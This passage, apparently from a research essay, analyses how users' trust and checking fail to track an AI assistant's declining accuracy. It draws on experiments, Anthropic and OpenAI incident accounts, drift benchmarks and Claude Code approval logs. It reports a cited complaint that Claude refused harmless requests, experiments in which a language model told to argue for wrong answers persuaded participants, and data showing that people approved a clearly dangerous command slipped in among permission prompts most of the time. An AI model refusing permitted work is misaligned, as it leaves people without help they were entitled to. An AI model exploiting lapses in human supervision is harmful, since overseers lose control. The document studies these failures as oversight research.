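| Equal weight for every trial so far | 83 | 83 |

About 25 people per group would be enough to distinguish an average answer of 83 from one of 70 or 72, if individual answers varied by about 15 points, as the least scattered trust ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment did. Distinguishing 72 from 70 would require nearly 900 people per group. When memory is this short, a gradual decline leaves too little over-trust for an ordinary laboratory study to detect. As with the coloured dots, the experimenters should also ask participants during the change whether they notice it, since their final estimates would not reveal this.

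### Trials, minutes and months

These lags are all measured in trials, which are short. Gao and Lee's value of 0.5 per trial for trust's own lag gives a time constant of about 1.4 trials, or six minutes. A rate of 5% per trial, which roughly reproduces Yang and colleagues' results, gives about 20 trials, or a little over four minutes for their participants. The chess players had ten moves to adjust, and even the juice plant studies lasted only three days.

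If the handler updated her trust with each answer as quickly as Yang and colleagues' participants did, her memory would span 20 answers, or one day's work. Her over-trust during the six-month decline would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, provided that she saw every mistake. But her estimate of the error rate would be too unstable to be useful, because each wrong answer would raise it by almost five percentage points, when the true rate in January was only 2%. A short memory works for an aid that fails three times in ten because mistakes are frequent enough to average out, but someone whose assistant fails once in fifty answers needs a much longer memory to form a stable estimate.

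People may well adjust their memory in this way, but experiments with aids that are right 50% to 90% of the time can't show how long that memory becomes when mistakes are rare. They also don't show what happens to trust over a weekend, or after a month on other work. This research doesn't support the two-month time constant that hid the decline in the earlier calculations, and only records of long-term use could support it.

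## Errors that users do not see

The calculations so far assume that the claims handler sees every mistake her assistant makes. If she misses one, she experiences it as a correct answer, so her trust can only follow the noticed error rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the share of mistakes she notices.

Suppose the user notices half of the assistant's errors. While the true error rate rises from 2% to 8% over six months, the rate she experiences rises from 1% to 4%. Even if she updated her belief instantly, she would underestimate the error rate by four percentage points at the end of June. If her belief also lagged by two months, she would put the error rate at about 3%. Four points of that gap would come from errors she never saw, and about one point from the lag.

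### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on what happens when people can't tell whether advice was right. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

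| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The percentages are the shares of people whom the language model persuaded in the fifth conversation. With feedback, people followed a model with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. The model that had never been right persuaded 48% and the model that had always been right persuaded 38%, but chance could easily explain that gap. In the third experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation,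 so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer they had been confident in.

Reliance started high and fell when people learned of errors. In the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, when it had no track record. After four correct conversations, it persuaded 90%. This increase was not reliable, although a comparison that better accounted for how often the model argued for the truth did suggest some gain. In the first experiment, the model that was never right persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. A user who starts with high trust and sees no errors has no reason to revise that trust, whether or not the assistant is accurate.

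People without feedback did resist some of the false claims. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the model that was always right persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the one that was never right persuaded 53%. Yet by the fifth conversation the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If the handler behaves like this, noticing something odd may not lower her trust. She might reword a doubtful sentence about a diagnosis without looking it up and still believe the assistant is right 98% of the time, because her estimate would include only the errors she had confirmed.

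Knowing about errors didn't always change behaviour either. In the first experiment, people who had been told four times that the model was wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its final answer. They were unsure of their own answer, and the model gave an argument for its answer.

These experiments differ greatly from six months of work in an insurance office. Each participant had five conversations in one session, most were students, and nobody earned more by being right. An adviser that tries to persuade people of a falsehood may also be harder to catch than an assistant that gets a date wrong by accident. But the experiments tested very large differences in quality. If a record of no correct answers has the same effect on reliance as a perfect one, a change from 98% to 92% is unlikely to have any effect unless the user has another way to find the errors,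 such as the handler's access to the medical report.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and never revealed which were correct. Participants could earn a bonus for estimating the system's accuracy well. The researchers found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This does not show that calibration stayed the same, because the statistical models that would have tracked it from case to case did not produce usable results.

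A smaller study tracked trust immediately after an assistant got worse. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) had 15 people use a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. A researcher secretly inserted faults into some of its responses, and a program estimated each person's trust after every response. The 144 steps included 25 such degradations, and the trust estimate did not change after 16 of them. This was similar for experts and non-experts. In the other nine cases, the estimate sometimes rose.

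An unchanged trust estimate doesn't prove that the person missed the fault. The program calculated trust mainly from whether she accepted the response and less from her ratings, so the estimate could stay the same if she noticed a small flaw but accepted the response anyway. The researchers chose this formula without validating it. The screen also displayed trust scores and warnings throughout, which may have influenced the ratings. Ding and colleagues say their results describe the program and can't support conclusions about users in general.

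Two details suggest that participants missed some errors. The trust estimate fell in three of the nine cases in which the chatbot corrected a response, perhaps because the correction revealed a flaw the participant had overlooked. And one participant, asked about a risk analysis, admitted, "I do not have the energy to read everything."

### Waiting for enough mistakes

A user who checks everything, and never misses a mistake, still has to wait. Suppose someone knows that her assistant used to get 2% of its answers wrong, and wonders whether the rate is now 4%. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of recognising the increase, she needs

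n = [(1.645·√(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84·√(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

checked tasks. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Among 390 tasks she would expect about eight mistakes at the old rate and sixteen at the new one, which is enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. At ten tasks a week, it would take her 39 weeks.

She can't safely conclude much before then. After ten weeks and 100 tasks, she would expect two mistakes at the old error rate and four at the new one. But even at the new rate, there is a 23% chance that she will have seen two or fewer, so it would be reasonable for her to be unconcerned at that point.

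The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes she knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from her own experience, she needs about 900 checked tasks from before the change and another 900 from after it, which would take about three and a half years at ten a week.

Someone with the handler's workload is much better off. At 100 tasks a week, she could recognise a rise in the error rate from a known 2% to 4% in about four weeks if she checked every answer, or in about sixteen weeks if she checked a quarter of them.

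Feedback can also arrive late. A claimant may discover a wrong date of surgery only when the insurer rejects the claim. If the handler hears about mistakes two months after she makes them, her estimate of the assistant's error rate is two months old. If that rate rises steadily by one point a month, her estimate will be two points too low. A running average with a two-month time constant eventually lags by the same amount, but the two would respond differently to a sudden change. With late feedback, her estimate would stay the same for two months and then catch up, whereas a running average would start moving at once.

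### When users check less

Checking can also decline as errors increase. Suppose the error rate doubles from 4% to 8% while the handler halves the share of answers she checks. Assume for simplicity that she chooses them at random and that a check always finds the mistake.

| Per 100 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 4 | 8 |
| Answers checked | 50 | 25 |
| Mistakes found | 2 | 2 |
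| Mistakes missed | 2 | 6 |
| Mistakes found per checked answer | 4% | 8% |

She finds two mistakes a week in both periods, so the assistant seems as good as ever, although three times as many wrong letters now go out. Dividing the mistakes she found by the number of answers she checked would show her that the error rate had doubled. She would need about 190 checked answers to be reasonably sure, which takes nearly eight weeks at the new pace and would have taken four at the old one.

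Dividing the errors found by the number of answers checked gives the right error rate only if the checked answers are typical. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people who saw no signs of the model's uncertainty did not check wrong answers reliably more often than right ones. When the interface showed how uncertain the model was about its whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. At those checking rates, a true error rate of 4% would look like about 5% among the checked answers, and 8% like about 10%. The measured rate would be slightly too high, but the doubling would still be visible.

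Why would anyone check less as an assistant gets worse? She might do it because the assistant used to be good. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn something up. If a mistake is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best checking time for a worker who believes the error rate is q is then

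V = κ · ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R)

Here c is the time lost to a mistake that gets through, and R is the time it takes to repair one she finds, both in minutes. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%.

With these figures, a handler who believes the error rate is 2% should check each letter for 4.3 minutes, and one who believes it is 8% should check for 11.2 minutes. If each is right about the rate, 0.85% of letters go out with errors in both cases, because the longer check catches the extra errors. But if the rate is 8% and a handler still believes it is 2%, about 3.4% go out with errors. She also finishes sooner than she would if she knew the true rate, so a manager who looked only at her speed would see an improvement.

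Lijo's model takes the worker's belief about the error rate as given. Suppose instead that the handler estimates the rate by dividing the mistakes she finds by all the letters she handles. She starts with the correct belief of 2% and checks for 4.3 minutes, finding 58% of the mistakes, so she sees a rate of 1.15%. She then cuts her checking to 1.5 minutes, finds 27% of the mistakes and sees a rate of 0.53%. That rate is too low to make checking worthwhile, so she stops. If the error rate later rises to 8%, she won't find out until somebody complains.

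If the rate had been 8% from the beginning and the handler had known it, her belief would have settled at about 7% and she would have kept checking. On these assumptions, an assistant that starts well and gets worse is more dangerous than one that was always bad. The handler could avoid the trap by allowing for the mistakes a short check misses, but she would have to know how many it misses.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that workers hold mistaken beliefs. In its model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, and a worker weighs that benefit against her effort. A small difference in her ability to detect errors, or in the AI's quality, can move her abruptly from checking its work to accepting it unchecked. This may suit her but harm her employer, who loses more from a wrong letter.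 According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), paying for accuracy may not solve the problem, because if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its game-theoretic model, one type of user checks every time until she has seen a run of good results, then checks only occasionally, and returns to constant checking if she finds a problem. The model assumes that a developer's product is either always safe or always unsafe, so a single check is enough to show which it is. But an assistant that is wrong 8% of the time passes 92% of single checks. A user who checked one answer in ten would find a mistake about once in 125 answers, which is just over a week for the handler but about three months for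 someone with ten tasks a week.

These predictions come from models, and there is less evidence about people. Lijo tested two of them on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people working with AI agents often checked intermediate results early in the session and did so less in the second half. Before the task, they rated their trust in language models in general at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and they later rated their trust in the system they used at 5.5. Fatigue and the wish to finish also played a part, so the rise in trust may not have caused the drop in checking. Users who let an agent act without approving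 each step give up even more checking.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant that answered questions about videos switched from giving helpful answers to giving deceptive ones. The share of cases in which people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Implausible answers evidently prompted some people to check more, which would break the loop, but most still didn't check. Subtler mistakes would presumably prompt fewer people to check.

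How much people check AI output in ordinary use is largely unknown. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. "At least some of the time" could mean every second answer or every hundredth, and a single survey can't show whether people check less as they get used to an assistant.

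### Telling the explanations apart

If the handler hasn't reacted to a decline by June, she may have adapted to it, may not yet have enough evidence, or may have stopped looking. Records of what she checked and what she found would help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What would help her notice or object |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | She has found plenty of mistakes, but her estimate lags behind them, or she knows the rate and calls it normal | Comparing June's answers with January's |
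| Statistical delay | She checks as much as before, but has not yet checked enough answers to be sure | Pooling her counts with colleagues' |
| Reduced checking | She checks a smaller share, and finds more mistakes per checked answer but no more per week | Checking a fixed random sample |

Statistical delay depends on the number of checked answers, so heavy users should notice a decline in fewer weeks than light users. Ten people who each check ten answers a week could together recognise a rise in the error rate from a known 2% to 4% in about four weeks. But pooling their checks doesn't help with mistakes they all overlook. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work with the same low rate of rare events may make the same errors, which adding more people doesn't cancel out.

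An experiment could control how much users check. Two groups would use an assistant whose error rate rises from 4% to 8% after they have used it long enough to know the 4% rate well. One group would check as much as they liked. For the other, a program would choose 25 answers a week at random, require users to check them, and mark every mistake. If only the second group noticed the increase, reduced checking or missed mistakes would explain the difference. If the second group needed many more than the roughly 190 checked answers that a careful count requires, their beliefs would be lagging behind the evidence they had seen. If they correctly put the rate at 8% but saw no reason to complain, their standard for an acceptable error rate would have changed.

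## Trust and supervision over months of real use

Only records of ordinary use can show what happens to trust over months. The companies that run AI assistants hold most of these records and publish few of them, usually after something has gone wrong. Anthropic has described two periods of several weeks in which its Claude models gave worse answers. Both accounts include a date for each fault, so readers can compare when quality fell with when users complained.

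| Fault or change | Began | First fix or reversal | What users met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Stray foreign characters, errors in code |
| Faulty choice of the next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 | Worse answers |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | A tool that seemed less intelligent |
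| Lost record of earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limit on messages | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Worse code |

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In early August 2025, the first fault sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Users began to complain at about the same time, but staff found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

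Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing error much worse, and complaints jumped the same day. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The company began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first reports. It started correcting the routing on September 4, thirty days after the error appeared, and finished on its own services on September 16.

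Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped, nobody immediately linked the increase to a traffic change that looked routine.

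A typical user would not have noticed an average misrouting rate of 0.8%. If every misrouted answer had been wrong, the error rate the claims handler saw would have risen from 2% to about 2.8%. To detect that increase reliably, she would have to check more than 2,000 answers, which would take about five months.

But few users experienced the average rate. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Suppose the handler sends her 100 weekly requests in five conversations of 20, and each conversation goes entirely to one kind of server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 4% of such users would have at least one bad conversation in a week, usually affecting a fifth of their requests. The other 96% would be unaffected and notice nothing. If each request were routed separately, about 55% would get at least one affected answer, but most of those would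 get only one or two.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. The other 70% never encountered the error, so their silence isn't evidence that they adapted to it.

### Three product changes in the spring of 2026

The next decline came from deliberate changes to Claude Code. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting to shorten long waits, and it explained the change in a message inside the product. Its own tests had shown much shorter waits and slightly worse results at the new setting, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and restored the higher setting 34 days after lowering it.

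The March 26 change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier actions. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Once Anthropic started investigating, it took more than a week to find the cause.

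The April 16 length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the limit after four days.

To users, these changes could have felt like one long, uneven decline. Each affected different sessions on a different schedule, and two overlapped for twelve days. But quality did not decline steadily, because it partly recovered on April 7 and again on April 10.

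### What early complaints can show

In both episodes, some users complained within days or weeks. This is consistent with the premise that trust lags quality by weeks or months, because the changes were sudden, and in the earlier calculations a sudden change stood out at first whatever the time constant. The speed of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how quickly users' baselines move.

How long customers keep complaining would be more informative. By the time Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting, a baseline with a time constant of two weeks would have closed 91% of the gap, and one of two months only 43%. Customers were still asking for the old setting shortly before April 7, which fits the slower baseline better. However, the March 26 bug had given them another reason to be unhappy, and some may have been new to the problem.

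Someone who complains about a decline must believe that the answers have got worse and still judge them by the earlier standard. The early complaints are therefore evidence that not *everyone's* expectations move slowly. They fit a user whose estimate of quality changes quickly but whose acceptance standard changes slowly. In the earlier calculations, only that combination led the handler to object by the end of June.

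The complaints are much weaker evidence about the typical user. Suppose a product has 100,000 users who take two months on average to notice a decline, with the same chance of noticing each day. About 1,650 of them will notice on the first day. If one in a hundred of those posts a complaint that day, the company receives about 16 complaints while more than 98% of its users have noticed nothing. Anthropic's two accounts don't give the number of complaints or the share of affected users who complained, so readers can't tell this case from one in which most people noticed at once.

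After lowering the default reasoning level, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector that made the setting easier to change, but most users kept the lower setting. They may have noticed a loss in quality and adapted to it, but they may also have noticed no loss, preferred faster answers, or ignored the notices.

From April 10 to April 16, the current version of Claude Code had none of the three identified problems, so a daily count of complaints might be enough to test how quickly trust recovered. If complaints stopped within a day or two, users were responding to how the tool behaved at the time. If they continued at nearly the same rate, low trust had outlasted its cause. A few users who had not installed the update would still have had the bug, so the count should be split by version.

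### Complaints without a confirmed fault

Users also complain when nobody can find much wrong. In autumn 2025, reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex was getting worse increased around the launch of a new model on September 15. OpenAI investigated thoroughly and found only small faults. It moved its staff to the same setup as its customers, removed more than 60 experimental switches from the software, and examined over 100 reports a day. It also tested every recent version of the tool and two months of changes to its prompts, and found no decline caused by either.

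One of the small faults bears on whether users overlook small differences. Tests had shown slightly worse performance on some older hardware. OpenAI then found some support for this by training statistical models to predict, from the details of a request, whether the user would keep using Codex. Users don't know which hardware handles their requests, so if those on the older hardware did leave more often, they were reacting to a small difference that no one had pointed out. That would count against an insensitive zone. But OpenAI published no figures for the effect, and slower responses could have put people off as easily as worse ones.

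Another fault made the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but an answer that suddenly switches to Korean is easy to recognise and post online. Complaints can be a poor measure of how common a fault is, because people complain more about a rare, bizarre mistake than a frequent, dull one.

In July 2026 a technology journalist described a different kind of decline, complaining in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had begun to lecture users and refuse harmless requests (Grush, 2026). In the article's poll of 168 readers, 36% agreed that Claude pushed back too hard, 14% had run into the problem once or twice, and 39% had not had it. Readers who click on an article with that title are not a random sample, and they could see the author's opinion before voting.

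Grush also made two comparisons that are more useful than the poll. Claude refused to help with a story about aliens and religion, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model. A person who had tried only once could have mistaken either reply for a trend. Grush found that older versions, which were still available, pushed back less than newer ones. An old version is a better standard than a memory of it because the version does not change. But this was one person's impression from different conversations, and the suggestion that Anthropic had tightened its safety rules under government pressure was a guess.

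A raised baseline can explain only part of the unconfirmed complaints. As an assistant improves, users get used to the improvement, and quality that once impressed them now disappoints. But suppose a user's baseline is a running average of the quality she has had. If quality rises and then stays level, the baseline climbs towards the new level but never passes it, so she has no lasting reason to complain. She will be disappointed only when quality dips below what she has recently had.

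Suppose a new version of an assistant completes 65% of coding tasks, up from 55%. Someone used to 65% might be annoyed by a week at 60%, although she would have welcomed that rate a few months earlier. But adaptation alone cannot explain why she would complain month after month about an assistant that stays at 65%. She might have expected it to keep improving, seen a better competitor, or begun to give it harder work. Her idea of an error might also have widened, as people's idea of "blue" did in an experiment when blue dots became rare.

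Companies sometimes confirm complaints quickly. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of OpenAI's Codex team acknowledged on May 15, 2026, that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse over the previous 48 hours, and announced a complete fix the next day. Two days is too short to test adaptation, because a baseline with a two-month time constant would have moved only 3% of the way to the new level.

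Users sometimes discover a change by means other than the quality of the answers. In an OpenAI forum thread from August 2026, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, people reported that a smaller model was answering while the screen still showed the name of the one they had chosen. One participant first noticed this on a weekend and thought it might have gone unnoticed for the previous two days. Another wrote that ordinary answers were hard to compare, but that the model name in the technical data was obviously wrong. These anecdotes come from people who noticed the change, so we can't tell from the thread how many others kept using the smaller model without noticing.

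### Testing the same model every day

Finding out whether an assistant has got worse or its user has become more demanding requires giving the assistant the same tasks repeatedly and marking the answers by the same rules. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) do this in *GardenBench* with just over a hundred short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a cipher or finding a route on a transit map. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. They ran most of the models daily and some of the most expensive ones less often. A complete run cost under $50.

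From August 17 to August 31, 2026, scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, but no model consistently rose or fell. Comparing today's results with yesterday's is therefore an unreliable way to judge an assistant, since the better of two models can easily score lower on a given day. However, two weeks is too short to rule out a slow decline, because a model losing one percentage point a month would have dropped only half a point.

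In an earlier trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and did worse the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection, but on July 27 Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, also fell behind two models that it had beaten the day before, which OpenAI's change cannot explain. Chance or a problem with that day's test could explain both drops.

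A study cited by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found a much larger difference over a longer interval. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two explicitly different versions. The drop was also in one narrow skill, so a person who never asked about prime numbers had no reason to notice it.

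Small samples limit what daily tests can detect. MarginLab, an independent tracker, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how large a change must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is about 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for four weeks' 1,400.

The April 2026 length limit lasted four days, long enough for 200 tasks. By the same arithmetic, a tracker would have needed a change of about seven points to detect it, so it would probably have missed a 3% drop. The lower reasoning default lasted long enough for 1,700 tasks, so a loss of a little over two points would have been detectable. If performance fell by one point a month, the tracker would not reliably detect the change from one month to the next. It would easily detect the six-point difference between January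 and the end of June, provided that someone had kept the January scores and compared the June scores with them.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* charts the two coding tools' daily scores like share prices, with each day's mark running from the previous day's score to that day's. This draws attention to daily movements, which are mostly noise. Even if a model never changed, a reader who treated every day outside the usual 5% limit as a real change would see about five false alarms in 95 days, on average. Frequent measurement can therefore strengthen the belief that an assistant is getting worse, unless the reader looks at the whole period.

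The changes a tracker can detect also depend on where it connects. GardenBench and the hourly tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues both send their questions directly to the models through their APIs. The changes of spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so neither method could have detected them. MarginLab runs Claude Code itself, so it might have detected them.

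Chauvin's method costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint, whereas an earlier attempt at daily testing stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin's method found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints it followed. Of the 37 suspected changes elsewhere, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it made changes regularly.

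Complaints become easier to interpret next to scores on fixed tasks.

| Complaints | Scores on fixed tasks | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | The assistant has got worse |
| Rise | Stay level | Users expect more or bring harder work, or the tests miss the fault |
| Stay level | Fall | Users have adapted, lack evidence or have stopped checking |
| Stay level | Stay level | No decline that matters to users |

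The adaptation hypothesis predicts that users will complain about a sudden decline in accuracy but not about a slow decline of the same size. No published record appears to compare complaint counts with repeated tests of the same product for long enough to check this. Published accounts also over-represent cases where users complained, because companies rarely investigate a decline that nobody has complained about.

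### How supervision changes with experience

Usage logs cover every user, not just those who complain, but they record reliance rather than trust. Claude Code is an agent, a program that can edit files and run commands on its own. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn off these requests for a whole session, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts an Anthropic study of how much autonomy people give AI agents. According to The Decoder's article on the same study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them auto-approved more than 40%. The share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude also rose, from about 5% to 9%. At five sessions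 per working day, 750 sessions take about seven months, which is the right timescale for studying slow adaptation.

Anthropic describes the shift towards auto-approval as gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust". It attributes the increase in interruptions to a change in working style. New users approve each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

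A rough calculation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose that every session has the same number of turns, and that the interruption rate depends only on whether the user has turned on auto-approval. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of the total, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. That difference is possible but extreme. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more often within each kind of session, perhaps because they recognise mistakes sooner or attempt harder work.

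The increase in interruptions can't be explained only by people getting used to the agent and paying less attention, since that would make interruptions fall. But it doesn't prove that people supervise well either. A person who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping the wrong ones, and she can only catch the problems she happens to see.

Better models could explain the rise in auto-approval without any lag in trust. A user's 750th session usually comes months after her first and may involve a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. If that is why she gives it more freedom, her trust is keeping pace with its reliability. To separate the effects of experience and date, Anthropic could compare people who started in different months. Later starters should auto-approve more from their first session if better models are the cause, but start near 20% like everyone else if experience is.

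Dropout alone could produce the entire curve, even if no user's behavior changed. Suppose 75 of every 100 new users are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, while the other 25 are trusting and auto-approve 50%. The average starts at 20%. If all the trusting users stay and only about eight of the cautious ones are left by session 750, the average rises to about 40%. That is a large loss of cautious users, but few people use any tool 750 times. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would rule out this explanation.

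Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift toward auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. Claude Code started by asking about every action, so even a person who had wanted autonomy from the beginning had to discover how to turn the questions off. Auto-approval could therefore rise gradually in the log among people whose trust had not changed.

The Decoder also lists more ambitious tasks among the reasons Claude works alone for longer. Unlike the other reasons, harder tasks tend to raise the error rate. Giving the agent more freedom may add no risk if the tasks are familiar, but a user who also gives it harder work increases the risk in two ways.

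Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle, which would mean that trust lags behind an *improvement*. Part of the evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But a sensible person would not leave a tool that fails half the time unsupervised on important work. METR's figure measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the logs measure how people let it operate, so the difference between them doesn't measure under-trust. Judging whether 40% auto-approval is too much or too little would require knowing the rate of harmful mistakes in those sessions and how it had changed.

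### Approving ninety-seven prompts in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the individual actions for which Claude Code asked permission. Anthropic suspects that many users were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in a thousand were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were still exercising some judgment.

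Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Willison, a programmer and blogger, accepted that constant confirmation requests wear people down but noted that auto mode still let 11% through.

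The drop from 17% to 5% happened within one session, so it can't be slow adaptation over months. It resembles visual search, where people need more evidence to report a target that rarely appears. Fatigue would have the same effect. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster and reading less. None of the testers were risking their own files, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product, but it is very unlikely to have invented a catch rate much lower than most people would guess.

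Even so, the result complicates the view that experienced users watch and intervene. Supervision can improve from month to month as a person learns what goes wrong, and still get worse every afternoon. If the handler checks her first ten letters carefully and her last ten hardly at all, most of the mistakes that reach claimants will come from the last ten. Logs that average over her day or compare one month with another won't show this change.

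By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without permission, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off entirely. The growth in these rules is measured across all users, so it reflects better models, new users and shared advice as well as growing experience. Rules also accumulate, because a person who writes one in March and forgets about it is still giving the agent that freedom in June, whether or not she would choose to do so again.

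That persistence could matter more for drift than any slow change in trust. Suppose the handler allows her assistant to send routine letters by itself in January, when 2% are wrong. By June she trusts it less and would refuse permission if asked again, but she isn't asked, so she still relies on it as much as before.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. From then on, an automated check approved most actions for users who had never changed their settings, so logs from before and after that date are not comparable as evidence about trust. Researchers who want to follow supervision across the change could study people who had already chosen a setting themselves, though these people probably care about supervision more than most.

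### Six months on one campus

Researchers can ask about trust directly in surveys. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. Participants' tasks included rating the reliability of AI from 1 to 8, reporting how often they used it, and working on four mathematical problems.

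| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Perceived reliability (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1–8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
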